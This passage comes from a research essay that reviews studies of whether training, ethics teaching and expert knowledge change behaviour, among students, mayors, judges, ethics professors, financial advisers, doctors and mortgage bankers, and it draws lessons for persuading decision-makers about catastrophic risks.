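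The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, with a different teacher. Nobody had announced the case or connected it with the game. In the case, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a large certain loss. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

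The story and the payoffs made racing look attractive. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and on its own suggested no clear pattern. A separate graph, on a different scale, showed the temperatures of races in which nothing had gone wrong. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. They would miss this if they felt reassured by the first graph and turned to the prize money.

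Sellier and colleagues had 290 students left after excluding those who might have known the case already. Of the 108 who hadn't yet played the game when they solved the case, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The abstract as first printed gave 29% as how much less likely trained students were to race. The journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, which matches the percentages, since the gap of 13.4 points is 19% of 72.2.

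Students chose their own sessions instead of being randomly assigned, and counted as trained if their session happened to fall before the case. This makes the study a natural experiment, and selection could have affected the results if better decision-makers tended to sign up early. The trained students did score slightly higher on a test of whether people check their first intuitive answer, although the game itself may have caused that. The effect remained after adjusting for these scores and students' grades.

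Sellier and colleagues also compared only the students who played close to the day of the case, because they should have differed less from each other. Among the 50 who played within a day of it, 50.0% of the trained students raced, compared with 85.7% of the untrained. If differences between the students had caused the overall gap, it should have been narrower in this group, but it was wider. The size of the gap is unreliable with so few students, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, which leaves more room for a chance result. Still, the training probably made some difference. The effect also seemed to last, because students who had played more than six weeks earlier did not race significantly more often than those who had played within the previous 11 days.

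The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it or pay more attention to the temperature. The game apparently made them less inclined to pile up reasons for what they already wanted to do, rather than teaching them more about the danger. Sellier and colleagues warn that students may have thought up their reasons after deciding. If the result is right, though, campaigners who keep adding reasons to stop could be neglecting the need to get people to question their reasons for going on.

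Most of the trained students still raced, which would matter a great deal wherever the unilateralist's curse applies. If five team leaders decided independently and raced as often as the students did, training all five would lower the chance that at least one of them races from 99.8% to 98.8%.

### Officials who could act on what they learned

Business students' answers in class have no consequences outside it, but economists have also measured what mayors and judges did with new information when they had the authority to act on it.

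Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal control over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) first tested whether research findings changed the minds of 764 local officials, most of them mayors. They asked the officials to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, then offered to reveal the result of a real evaluation from another country. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the result. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States. After seeing a result, the officials moved their guesses a little over a third of the way towards it.

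About 28% of the officials didn't change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the evidence. Rounding may explain some of this, because they could only answer in fairly coarse steps. But attention checks confirmed that they had taken in the finding. So a sizeable minority may have understood the evidence and been unmoved by it, even though few people have strong feelings about the size of an effect on test scores.

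In a separate experiment on policy, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 newly elected mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter described research showing that people pay more of their taxes when they get a reminder letter, and handed out a short summary. In one study from Peru, a simple letter had raised compliance by 10%. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

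Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. Of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% were using reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

To get this estimate, the researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended. They couldn't simply compare mayors who attended with mayors who didn't, because those who attended were younger and more likely to have a degree. The difference between the invited and uninvited groups must have been only about 4 points, because most invited mayors never heard the talk. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be close to zero or close to 20 points.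 The finding is supported by the similar answers that mayors and tax officials gave. The tax officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so someone in the mayor's office had evidently passed the information on.

The short talk was still affecting policy more than a year later, which is encouraging for anyone who briefs politicians. But Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not politically sensitive. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well. Most importantly, the talk gave mayors a way to raise the extra tax revenue they already wanted, whereas acting on a catastrophic risk argument usually requires people to give up something they want.

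A two-week economics course changed the American judges who took it. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught it to almost half of all US federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it, including a stay at a beach hotel where judges could bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, though one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got the less contentious topics. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied how judges ruled before and after they attended.

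The researchers compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with how decisions changed among colleagues on the same court who took it in other years. They left out judges who never went, because those judges' decisions were already following a different trend before the course. The organisers admitted applicants in the order they applied, and for the first decade there were more applicants than places, so the year a judge got in depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so it is unlikely that judges simply received different cases after the course.

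Ash and colleagues found that judges in the appeals courts used more economic language after the course. They also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, which many of the course's economists regarded as costly interference. In the trial courts, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The likely reason is the economic theory of deterrence, which holds that harsh punishment can make up for a low chance of getting caught. The increase was smaller, and not statistically significant, for drug offences, which Friedman and others thought should not be crimes.

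The evidence on the agencies has some weaknesses. In several analyses, judges' votes had started to shift before they took the course, so some may have signed up because they were already changing their minds. The effect also disappears when each case is given equal weight, rather than each judge in each year. Because the comparison group eventually took the course too, the method can detect only changes over the first few years.

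If the effect is real, experienced professionals can change important decisions after learning a new set of ideas. But the judges did not become generally more cautious. They began to vote against agencies that included those responsible for workplace safety and pollution. The course taught them to consider the costs of regulation, and they gave those costs more weight. They also gave harsher sentences, though the course had barely covered sentencing, so organisers can't fully control what students take from a course.

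It is also unclear whether the course affected judges by improving their understanding. In a 2022 version of the paper, Ash and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether the judges had learned useful tools or had absorbed the course's pro-business outlook. Two weeks with famous economists may change whom a judge admires as well as what the judge knows. A half-hour meeting about extinction risk gives an official much less opportunity for either change.

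### What the choices cost

The people in these studies had little to lose by acting on what they learned. Federal judges have jobs for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions, so a judge whose view of regulation changed after the course could act on it in the next case without losing money, status or office. The mayors who sent out letters stood to gain revenue. People who get vaccinated lose an hour and have a sore arm, but they gain protection. Even the students who withdrew from the race lost only imaginary money.

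Few of these decisions required enough sacrifice to show much caution, and no one had to worry about a competitor. A mayor who ignores the research on reminder letters gives the mayor of the next town no advantage, and a patient who gets vaccinated loses no ground to one who refuses. The leader of an AI company who delays a release may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that doesn't. Since warnings work better when the precaution requires little sacrifice, they would probably work less well there, but no one can tell from a vaccination trial how much less. To find out, researchers would have to give people a competitive lead worth real money and then warn half of them that keeping it was dangerous.

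## Does ethics teaching change conduct?

Ethics teaching is a closer parallel to catastrophic risk arguments than vaccination is, because a vaccine mainly protects the person who gets it. Acting on a moral argument often means giving something up for others, and acting on a catastrophic risk argument requires a few people to give up money or status so that everyone is safer. If understanding such arguments is enough to change what people do, the effect should be easiest to see in those who know moral arguments best.

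### Professors of ethics

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent years studying whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues. In Aeon (2015), he recalled asking his seven-year-old son the same question. His son replied that children who always talk about sharing mostly want other children to share with them.

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, all at universities in five US states. The survey asked how morally good or bad certain actions were, and then what the professors themselves did. It covered eight issues: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and filling in questionnaires honestly. Since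 people tend to flatter themselves in surveys, Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some of the answers against voting records, membership lists and the professors' replies to emails that seemed to come from undergraduates. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any of the issues.

The table below shows some of the results from *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014). Only the first two rows of conduct are based on observation, and the rest are based on the professors' own reports.

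| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last dinner | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| *Opinion:* regularly eating such meat is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |

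The ethicists held much stricter opinions about eating meat than professors in other fields, but what they ate for dinner differed much less. Charity is the only measure on which the ethicists look clearly better than other philosophers, and even that is doubtful because of how people responded to the survey. The researchers offered half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for returning it, and the offer detectably raised the response rate only among the other philosophers.

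Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures of conduct, including slamming doors during conference talks and failing to pay the conference fee. Ethicists did the wrong thing in 20.8% of the observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ethicists behaving 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse, so a large overall difference on these measures is unlikely. But the researchers chose the measures partly because they were easy to count, and they don't cover, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

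The best-known result concerns missing, possibly stolen, library books. Schwitzgebel searched the catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for fairly obscure philosophy books, which mostly specialists borrow. Of the ethics books off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books. This is weak evidence. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so they should expect about one false alarm among 18 measures. The borrowers may also have been graduate students rather than professors.

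Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported acting on them. There was a hint of this in the American survey, where 27% of ethicists reported eating no mammal meat in a typical week, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. However, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, suspected people of fudging this answer, because the weekly totals didn't fit what the same people reported about their last dinner.

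A blog post, *Ethicists should look less ethical*, objects that these tests judge ethicists by ordinary moral standards. If ethicists had made real progress, their conduct might look odd or even worse to everyone else, as some of Peter Singer's opinions do. This is a fair objection to measuring how often ethicists vote or call their mothers. It is a weaker objection to the tests of meat-eating, because most of the ethicists endorsed the standard that many of them then failed to meet.

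### Why the experts might behave like everyone else

One explanation is rationalisation, in which people decide what to do on other grounds and then find reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares moral reasoning to a lawyer who argues for whatever the client already wants, and cites the studies of ethicists in support. Schwitzgebel and Rust distinguish a harmless version, where the reasons come too late to affect what the person does, from a toxic one, where someone does what they would otherwise have resisted because they found a clever justification. Their example of the toxic version is a professor who is tempted to steal a library book and does so after inventing a spurious argument that it is all right.

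Apart from the missing books, there is little sign that ethicists behave worse than their colleagues, which we would expect if the toxic version were common. Across all the measures, opinions and behaviour correlated at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and these figures don't differ significantly. Both versions predict an unusually high correlation for ethicists, because they would adjust their opinions to fit their behaviour. Ethicists also tend to hold a stricter view of eating meat, whereas meat-eaters looking for an excuse should end up with a relaxed one.

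The results fit better with the idea that ethicists do learn something from the arguments but don't act on it. Charity is the clearest case. Ethicists were the least likely to deny that a typical professor should donate, and those who named a percentage named a higher one. But their opinions about how much people should give correlated less strongly with how much they gave themselves (0.33, compared with 0.62 for professors in other fields). This pattern isn't a general rule, because on voting the correlation between opinion and behavior was 0.36 for ethicists and almost zero for professors in other fields.

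In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel proposes that people can accept a moral argument without changing their behavior because most of them aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than good by an absolute standard. Suppose a philosopher becomes convinced that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, but most of the department still orders burgers. The philosopher now thinks worse of everyone, including themselves, but feels little need to change because they are no worse than their colleagues. If the theory is right, a scientist who comes to believe that their field is dangerous would mostly judge their own conduct by what other scientists in the field do. The surveys are compatible with this theory but can't test it, because they didn't compare ethicists whose colleagues behave well with those whose colleagues behave badly.

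The averages could also hide real effects of reflection. Reflection might make some people more generous and give others excuses, so that the effects cancel out, or it might help only with the subject a person works on. Rust and Schwitzgebel raise this last possibility and point out that people at conference sessions on environmental ethics left less litter than people at other sessions (3% compared with 12%). But the 3% comes from an audience of 67, two of whom left litter.

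These explanations all assume that ethicists would have behaved like other professors if they had gone into a different field. Schwitzgebel and Rust call this assumption plausible but unproven. If people who struggle to behave well are drawn to ethics, years of reflection might have raised them to the average, and the surveys would show the same results. An experiment on teaching can avoid this selection problem.

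### A class on eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes what its authors believed was the first controlled experiment on whether university philosophy classes change conduct in real life. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat after such a class. Schwitzgebel expected students to change their opinions but not what they ate, as the professors seemed to have done.

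The 1,332 students were taking four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. During one week, about half read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and discussed it for 50 minutes in small groups. The others did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a short campaigning film at home.

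The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, 52% contained meat before the class. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, while it stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. Of the students who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

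Students were assigned to topics only partly at random. In the spring courses, they signed up for discussion groups without knowing which would cover meat, and the researchers opened places gradually so that paired groups filled at the same pace. They couldn't arrange this in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. More than half of the students had also watched at least some of the film, which showed footage from factory farms. Students might therefore have responded to the argument, the film or a teacher they liked.

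To separate these, the same researchers ran a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). This time all 730 students studied meat ethics, most of the assistants ate meat, and only half of the discussion groups saw the film. The comparison group was 226 students who weren't taking any of the courses.

| Share of all purchases containing meat | Before | After |
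|---|---|---|
| Class with film | 30% | 21% |
| Class without film | 30% | 25% |
| No class | 31% | 30% |

Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as students with vegetarian assistants, so a committed teacher doesn't seem to be necessary. The film probably isn't either, although the fall in meat buying among students who didn't see it was only just statistically significant. Few students paid with their student cards, so the researchers had receipts for just 113 of the 730 and can't say confidently whether the film added to the effect. Overall, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between those who only discussed the article and those who watched the upsetting footage first.

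Peers may have influenced students more than teachers did. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% to 79% across groups, far more than chance would explain. One assistant remembered a student standing up to announce that they would pledge, which seemed to persuade others to pledge too. Schwitzgebel's theory of moral mediocrity would predict roughly this kind of peer influence, though the researchers didn't set out to test the theory and the groups differed in other ways.

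Hardly any students became vegetarian, and those who agreed with the argument did not always act on it. Students who said afterwards that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month still bought meat in 17% of their purchases, compared with 26% for everyone else.

The change may not last long. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who gave economics students at Occidental College a talk on the climate and health effects of meat and tracked their lunches and dinners for an academic year. The share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54% right after the talk, then gradually returned to roughly its original level by the end of the year.

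These experiments conflict with the surveys of professors less than they seem to. The researchers observed the students within weeks or months of the lesson, while many of the professors had first encountered the arguments years before. The surveys were also too small to detect a modest effect. Compared with professors in other fields, ethicists could have been anywhere from 18.5 percentage points less likely to have eaten meat at dinner to 2 points more likely. This range easily includes a drop as large as the one seen among the students.

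### A code of ethics for software developers

Many professions teach ethics by giving their members a written code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society, has had one since 1972 and describes it as a basis for making ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

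Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a new company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what they would do in 11 situations taken from real dilemmas, such as whether to take confidential data home to finish a job.

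The code of ethics made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised when regulators were testing a car and cut its pollution only then. Of the professionals with the code of ethics in front of them, 43% were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those without it.

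This is weaker evidence against teaching ethics than it might appear. Participants read the code once, for a questionnaire, and the comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because the choices were hypothetical, it also measured intentions rather than conduct.

When the researchers asked whether any of the situations reminded them of the news, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students were. Students who follow the news may be more conscientious, or may have guessed what the researchers were testing. But a real case that cost a company some $30 billion is also plausibly easier to remember than a principle. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect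 their own decisions with cases like it, but people who warn of a catastrophe that has never happened have no such case to cite.

Most research on ethics courses doesn't measure conduct, so it can't help settle whether the courses change it. In 2017 Watts and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of many studies of ethics teaching in the sciences. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out, it didn't try to assess behaviour, because nearly all the available studies had tested knowledge of standards, moral attitudes or skill at moral reasoning. Good results on such tests show that students understood the course, but not whether a scientist who can explain why falsifying data is wrong will resist doing so when a grant is about to run out. Schwitzgebel and colleagues consider the research on business and medical ethics courses no better, with weak results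 that rely on laboratory tasks or self-reports.

### An exam with fewer questions about ethics

A change to an American licensing exam offers a better test, because it affected thousands of careers and regulators record advisers' misconduct. People who sell investments in the United States must pass further exams before they can also charge for advice. One of these, the Series 66, has a technical part, on subjects such as financial ratios and types of investment, and a part on rules and ethics. The rules and ethics part includes what advisers must disclose, how they may charge, when they may hold a client's money, and their duty to put the client's interests first.

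Before 2010, rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam, and technical material made up the rest. In January 2010, after calls for more technical training, regulators gave the two parts equal weight. Advisers who qualified after that still had to learn some ethics, but they had less reason to spend time on it.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, treated the change as a natural experiment. Using records of nearly 1.2 million people who worked at US brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017, they compared advisers who had passed the old exam with those who had passed the new one and worked for the same employer, in the same place and year. Those who had passed the old exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in a given year.

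The comparison within firms matters because firms differ a great deal in what they tolerate, and a nationwide comparison might have picked up a difference between careful banks and careless ones. Kowaleski and colleagues also allowed for experience, since people who sat the old exam had usually been working for longer. They concluded that the exam hadn't merely attracted a different sort of candidate. Still, nobody assigned advisers to an exam at random, and people who qualified before 2010 started out in a different labour market from those who came later, so some difference between the generations could remain. The records also include only the misconduct that someone noticed.

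According to Roddel (2019), in a University of Notre Dame article also titled *Can ethics be taught?*, advisers who had passed the old exam were also less likely to commit fraud and theft. People know these are wrong without taking an exam, so ignorance of the rules can't be the only reason advisers with less training broke them. The researchers think the exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable.

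Kowaleski and colleagues base their explanation on the work of the economist Gary Becker, who analysed crime as a choice that depends partly on costs and benefits and partly on moral scruples. They suggest that ethics training made advisers value their reputation more and feel worse about breaking the rules, although an employer's culture could strengthen or weaken both effects. Advisers have a lot to lose from misconduct, because an online database holds details of their backgrounds. About one in twelve has misconduct on record. An adviser tempted to sell a client an unsuitable fund knows which rule forbids it and that a future employer could learn of a complaint.

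According to *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020), the extra ethics questions made the most difference to the least experienced advisers and little or none to people who had already committed misconduct in earlier jobs. The researchers compare this to priming, in which early exposure to the material prepares people to behave well when they are tempted later.

The training also affected where advisers were willing to work. In 2016 the public learned that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Many advisers left, and those who had passed the old exam were the most likely to go. Across brokerage firms, a scandal was more likely to break in the year after advisers with more ethics training left. These advisers had apparently noticed the warning signs before the public did.

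An adviser who gives up a job over misconduct doesn't necessarily protect the clients who stay. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), a study of American advisers between 2004 and 2019, found that honest advisers are more likely than dishonest ones to leave a firm after misconduct there increases. A one-standard-deviation rise in misconduct widened the gap between the two groups' departure rates by 14.6% of the average departure rate. Honest advisers prefer firms that tolerate less misconduct, so more tolerant firms end up with fewer of them. Ethics training might therefore make individual advisers behave better while leaving the worst firms with nobody inclined to object. The same could happen at a company that builds a dangerous technology, if the employees who best understand the danger are also the first to resign.

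### What the successful teaching had in common

Only a few of these studies measured conduct. They differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which differences matter, but some explanations fit better than others.

The students and the advisers both learned about specific acts. A student at a lunch counter can tell whether a sandwich contains chicken, and an adviser can tell whether a signature is forged. With a general principle, such as avoiding harm, people have to notice that it applies to what they are about to do. But being specific isn't enough to change conduct. Giving away 10% of one's income is as specific as skipping a burger, and 89% of ethicists rated it as morally good. Among ethicists who gave anything, the typical reported amount was 3.7% of income, almost the same as for professors in other fields.

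One likely reason for the difference is how much people have to give up. A student who orders the bean burrito gives up very little, whereas a professor who donates a tenth of their salary gives up a lot of money. Honesty may also cost an adviser money, since misconduct can be lucrative, but the law and the adviser's concern for their reputation also encourage honesty. Professors who eat meat or give little to charity break no rule and lose no standing among colleagues who do the same. Building a risky technology is usually legal as well, and may be what a person's colleagues most admire. On this evidence, teaching people about the danger would probably work better alongside rules that define recklessness and records of who broke them.

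Reaching people early also seems to help. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unsettled. The exam mostly influenced advisers new to the industry, and those with several years of experience responded least or not at all. The people who decide whether to build a dangerous technology tend to be well into their careers, so a course for graduate students might achieve more than a briefing for executives, but only if the students still remember it when they are in charge.

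## How doctors and bankers act on risks they know

Doctors and bankers deal with particular dangers every working day, so they have little chance to forget what they learned about them. Researchers can also use records of the medicines doctors buy for themselves and the houses bankers buy to compare what these experts know with what they do when their own health or money is at stake.

### Doctors as patients

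In *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021), the economists Frakes, Gruber and Jena compared the care that US military physicians received as patients with the care other military personnel received. The physicians did only slightly better at getting care that health policy experts consider valuable and avoiding care that experts consider mostly wasteful. Patients' ignorance therefore seems to explain little of the unnecessary and missed care. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers' suggestion that even nearly fully informed patients generally defer to the doctor treating them. For example, a surgeon with back pain may know that a scan is unlikely to help but agree to one because a colleague recommends it.

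In Sweden, people with medical knowledge follow official advice on medicines less often than other people do. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues studied 63 guidelines and the prescription records of nearly 5.9 million people. Some guidelines recommend a drug, such as a statin after a heart attack, while others warn against one, such as certain sleeping pills for people aged 75 or over. Swedish patients pay little for prescriptions, so cost is unlikely to be why they ignore the advice.

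The researchers compared people who were doctors, or whose partner, parent or child was one, with people of similar age, income and education who had no doctor in the close family. People without a doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, and people with access to one followed them 50.6% of the time. The gap was wider for the doctors themselves:

| Group | How much less often they followed the guidelines |
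|---|---|
| Doctors | 8.4 percentage points |
| Doctors and their close relatives | 3.8 points |
| Close relatives of doctors only | 1.8 points |
| Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and their close relatives | 0.9 points |

Income doesn't explain this, because people in well-paid occupations tend to follow the guidelines more often, and doctors are a striking exception. A preference for taking medication doesn't explain it either. People with access to a doctor did buy more prescription drugs, but they fell short by about as much on guidelines that recommend a drug (2.9 points) as on guidelines that warn against one (3.4 points).

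People with medical knowledge may depart from guidelines more often because they can better judge when one doesn't suit a particular patient. If so, they should depart most from guidelines that have weak evidence behind them. Finkelstein and colleagues found some sign of this among pregnant women. Those with access to a doctor were 2.3 points less likely to follow the advice on drugs that women should take in pregnancy only when clearly needed, and 1.2 points less likely to follow it on drugs that they shouldn't take at all. But among the other guidelines that the researchers could grade, the gap was almost as large where the evidence was strong (3.4 points) as where it was weaker (3.7 points).

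Carelessness or overconfidence could also explain these results. Finkelstein and colleagues cite several studies in which patients fared worse when doctors departed from prescribing guidelines, and evidence that Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall. Their own records show what people bought but not whether ignoring the advice harmed them, so the study can't settle which explanation is right. Ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the low adherence, though, because the people with the most knowledge followed the advice least.

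The widest gap, 5.2 points, was for the six guidelines on antibiotics. Several of these tell doctors to start with a narrow antibiotic, which kills fewer kinds of bacteria, so that bacteria don't become resistant to the broader ones. As with precautions against catastrophic risk, this mostly benefits other people, and a parent whose child has an infection may prefer the drug most likely to work at once. The people best placed to understand the danger of resistance followed this small set of guidelines less often than others did.

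### Doctors and cigarettes

Doctors responded very differently to the evidence on smoking. Smoking was common among them in 1950, when the first large studies linked cigarettes with lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. In *Trends in Cigarette Smoking Among US Physicians and Nurses*, Nelson and colleagues (1994) used national surveys to track smoking from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from 18.8% to 3.3%, while the share of all American adults who smoked fell from about 37% to about 26%.

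Knowing about lung cancer probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Nurses work in the same hospitals and see the same patients, yet smoking among registered nurses fell only from 31.7% to 18.3%. Among licensed practical nurses, who have less training, it fell from 37.1% to 27.2%. Differences in medical knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could differences in income and education, since smoking fell faster among Americans with degrees. Some of the decline among doctors also came from smokers retiring and young people who had never smoked taking their place.

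Even so, a fall to 3.3% is far larger than the effects of warnings in most experiments, and it is the best evidence in medicine that understanding a risk can produce lasting caution. Doctors had decades to absorb evidence that became overwhelming, and many watched patients die of the disease. Quitting an addiction is hard, but the person who quits gets most of the benefit, while a parent who accepts the narrower antibiotic gets almost none. That difference could explain why doctors acted on one danger and not the other, although Swedish prescriptions and American smoking differ in too many other ways to be sure.

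### What mortgage bankers believed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments, a practice called securitisation. Many of the loans went to people who were unlikely to keep up their payments. The bankers might have continued because they didn't know that house prices could collapse, because they had heard this argued and didn't believe it, or because the work paid so well that they carried on even though they believed it.

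Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A briefing can help someone who doesn't know about a danger. Someone who knows the argument and rejects it needs better evidence, or a reason to question their own confidence. A banker who already expects a crash but stays for the bonus will probably change course only if the pay or the rules change.

Many people have assumed that greed was the main problem, which is plausible given the sums involved. According to a statement in U.S. *Senate Hearing 112-477*, major Wall Street banks paid out an estimated $137 billion in 2007, including about $33 billion in year-end bonuses. Bankers' decisions about their own homes offer a way to test this explanation, because a banker who expected a crash might still have sold mortgage securities to strangers for a bonus, but would have had no such reason to gamble with personal savings.

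In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) selected 400 people from the guest list of the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or other mid-level managers who bought, sold or priced mortgage securities. The researchers used public records to trace every home these people had bought or sold, and did the same for 400 stock market analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law.

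House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Managers who saw this coming could have sold a home before the fall, or at least avoided buying another. In 2005, though, they sold off fewer homes than the other groups did, and they bought more:

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
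| Homes sold and not replaced | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that the managers had bought significantly more than the analysts, after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The managers had also bought more than the lawyers, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. The difference between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

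The managers' timing cost them money as well. The researchers estimated that all three groups would have done better if they had kept whatever homes they owned in 2000 and never traded. Compared with this benchmark, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Within the industry, people at firms that issued the securities did about 6 points worse than people at firms that invested in them. This is evidence against the popular theory that the sellers knew the market would collapse and the buyers didn't.

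Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases. The average income of managers who bought a home rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and bought a cheaper home relative to that income. Instead, average spending on a home rose from 3.2 times a manager's annual income in the earlier period to 3.4 times in the later one. The income figures are rough because they come from mortgage applications, which probably leave out some forms of pay.

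Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who expected a collapse also bought houses. John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor famous for betting on the crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed. He never lived there and later sold it for just over $5 million.

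These examples show that buying a house doesn't prove someone is optimistic about house prices, since people also buy houses to live in and to impress their friends. But Paulson stood to gain far more from a crash than he could lose on his townhouse, whereas a mid-level manager usually had a large share of their wealth in their home and few ways to insure it. Analysts and lawyers also presumably like big houses as much as mortgage bankers do, so that taste probably doesn't explain differences between the groups. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. Some individuals may have expected the crash, but the records make it unlikely that most of the industry expected it and went ahead anyway.

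In emails that emerged in lawsuits, bankers described their own mortgage securities as garbage, but a banker could know that a loan was bad without expecting a national collapse. If a borrower stops paying while house prices are rising, the lender can take the house and sell it for more than the loan. Such lending becomes disastrous only when prices fall in many places together. Cheng and colleagues cite an account by the writer Michael Lewis in which prominent traders didn't believe that this could happen. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, an executive at the insurer AIG, told investors that it was hard to imagine any realistic scenario in which the company lost a single dollar on its mortgage deals. The bankers may therefore have understood most of the argument but rejected, or never considered, the possibility of a widespread fall in prices.

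Pay could still have had an indirect effect. People who earn a lot from rising prices have a motive to believe that prices will keep rising, and colleagues who share that motive can reassure each other. Cheng and colleagues can't tell whether this is why the managers were unaware, but they warn that changing pay may not be enough to prevent the next crisis. A banker who sincerely shares their colleagues' optimism will take too much risk even under a well-designed bonus scheme.

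### Appointing someone to watch the risk

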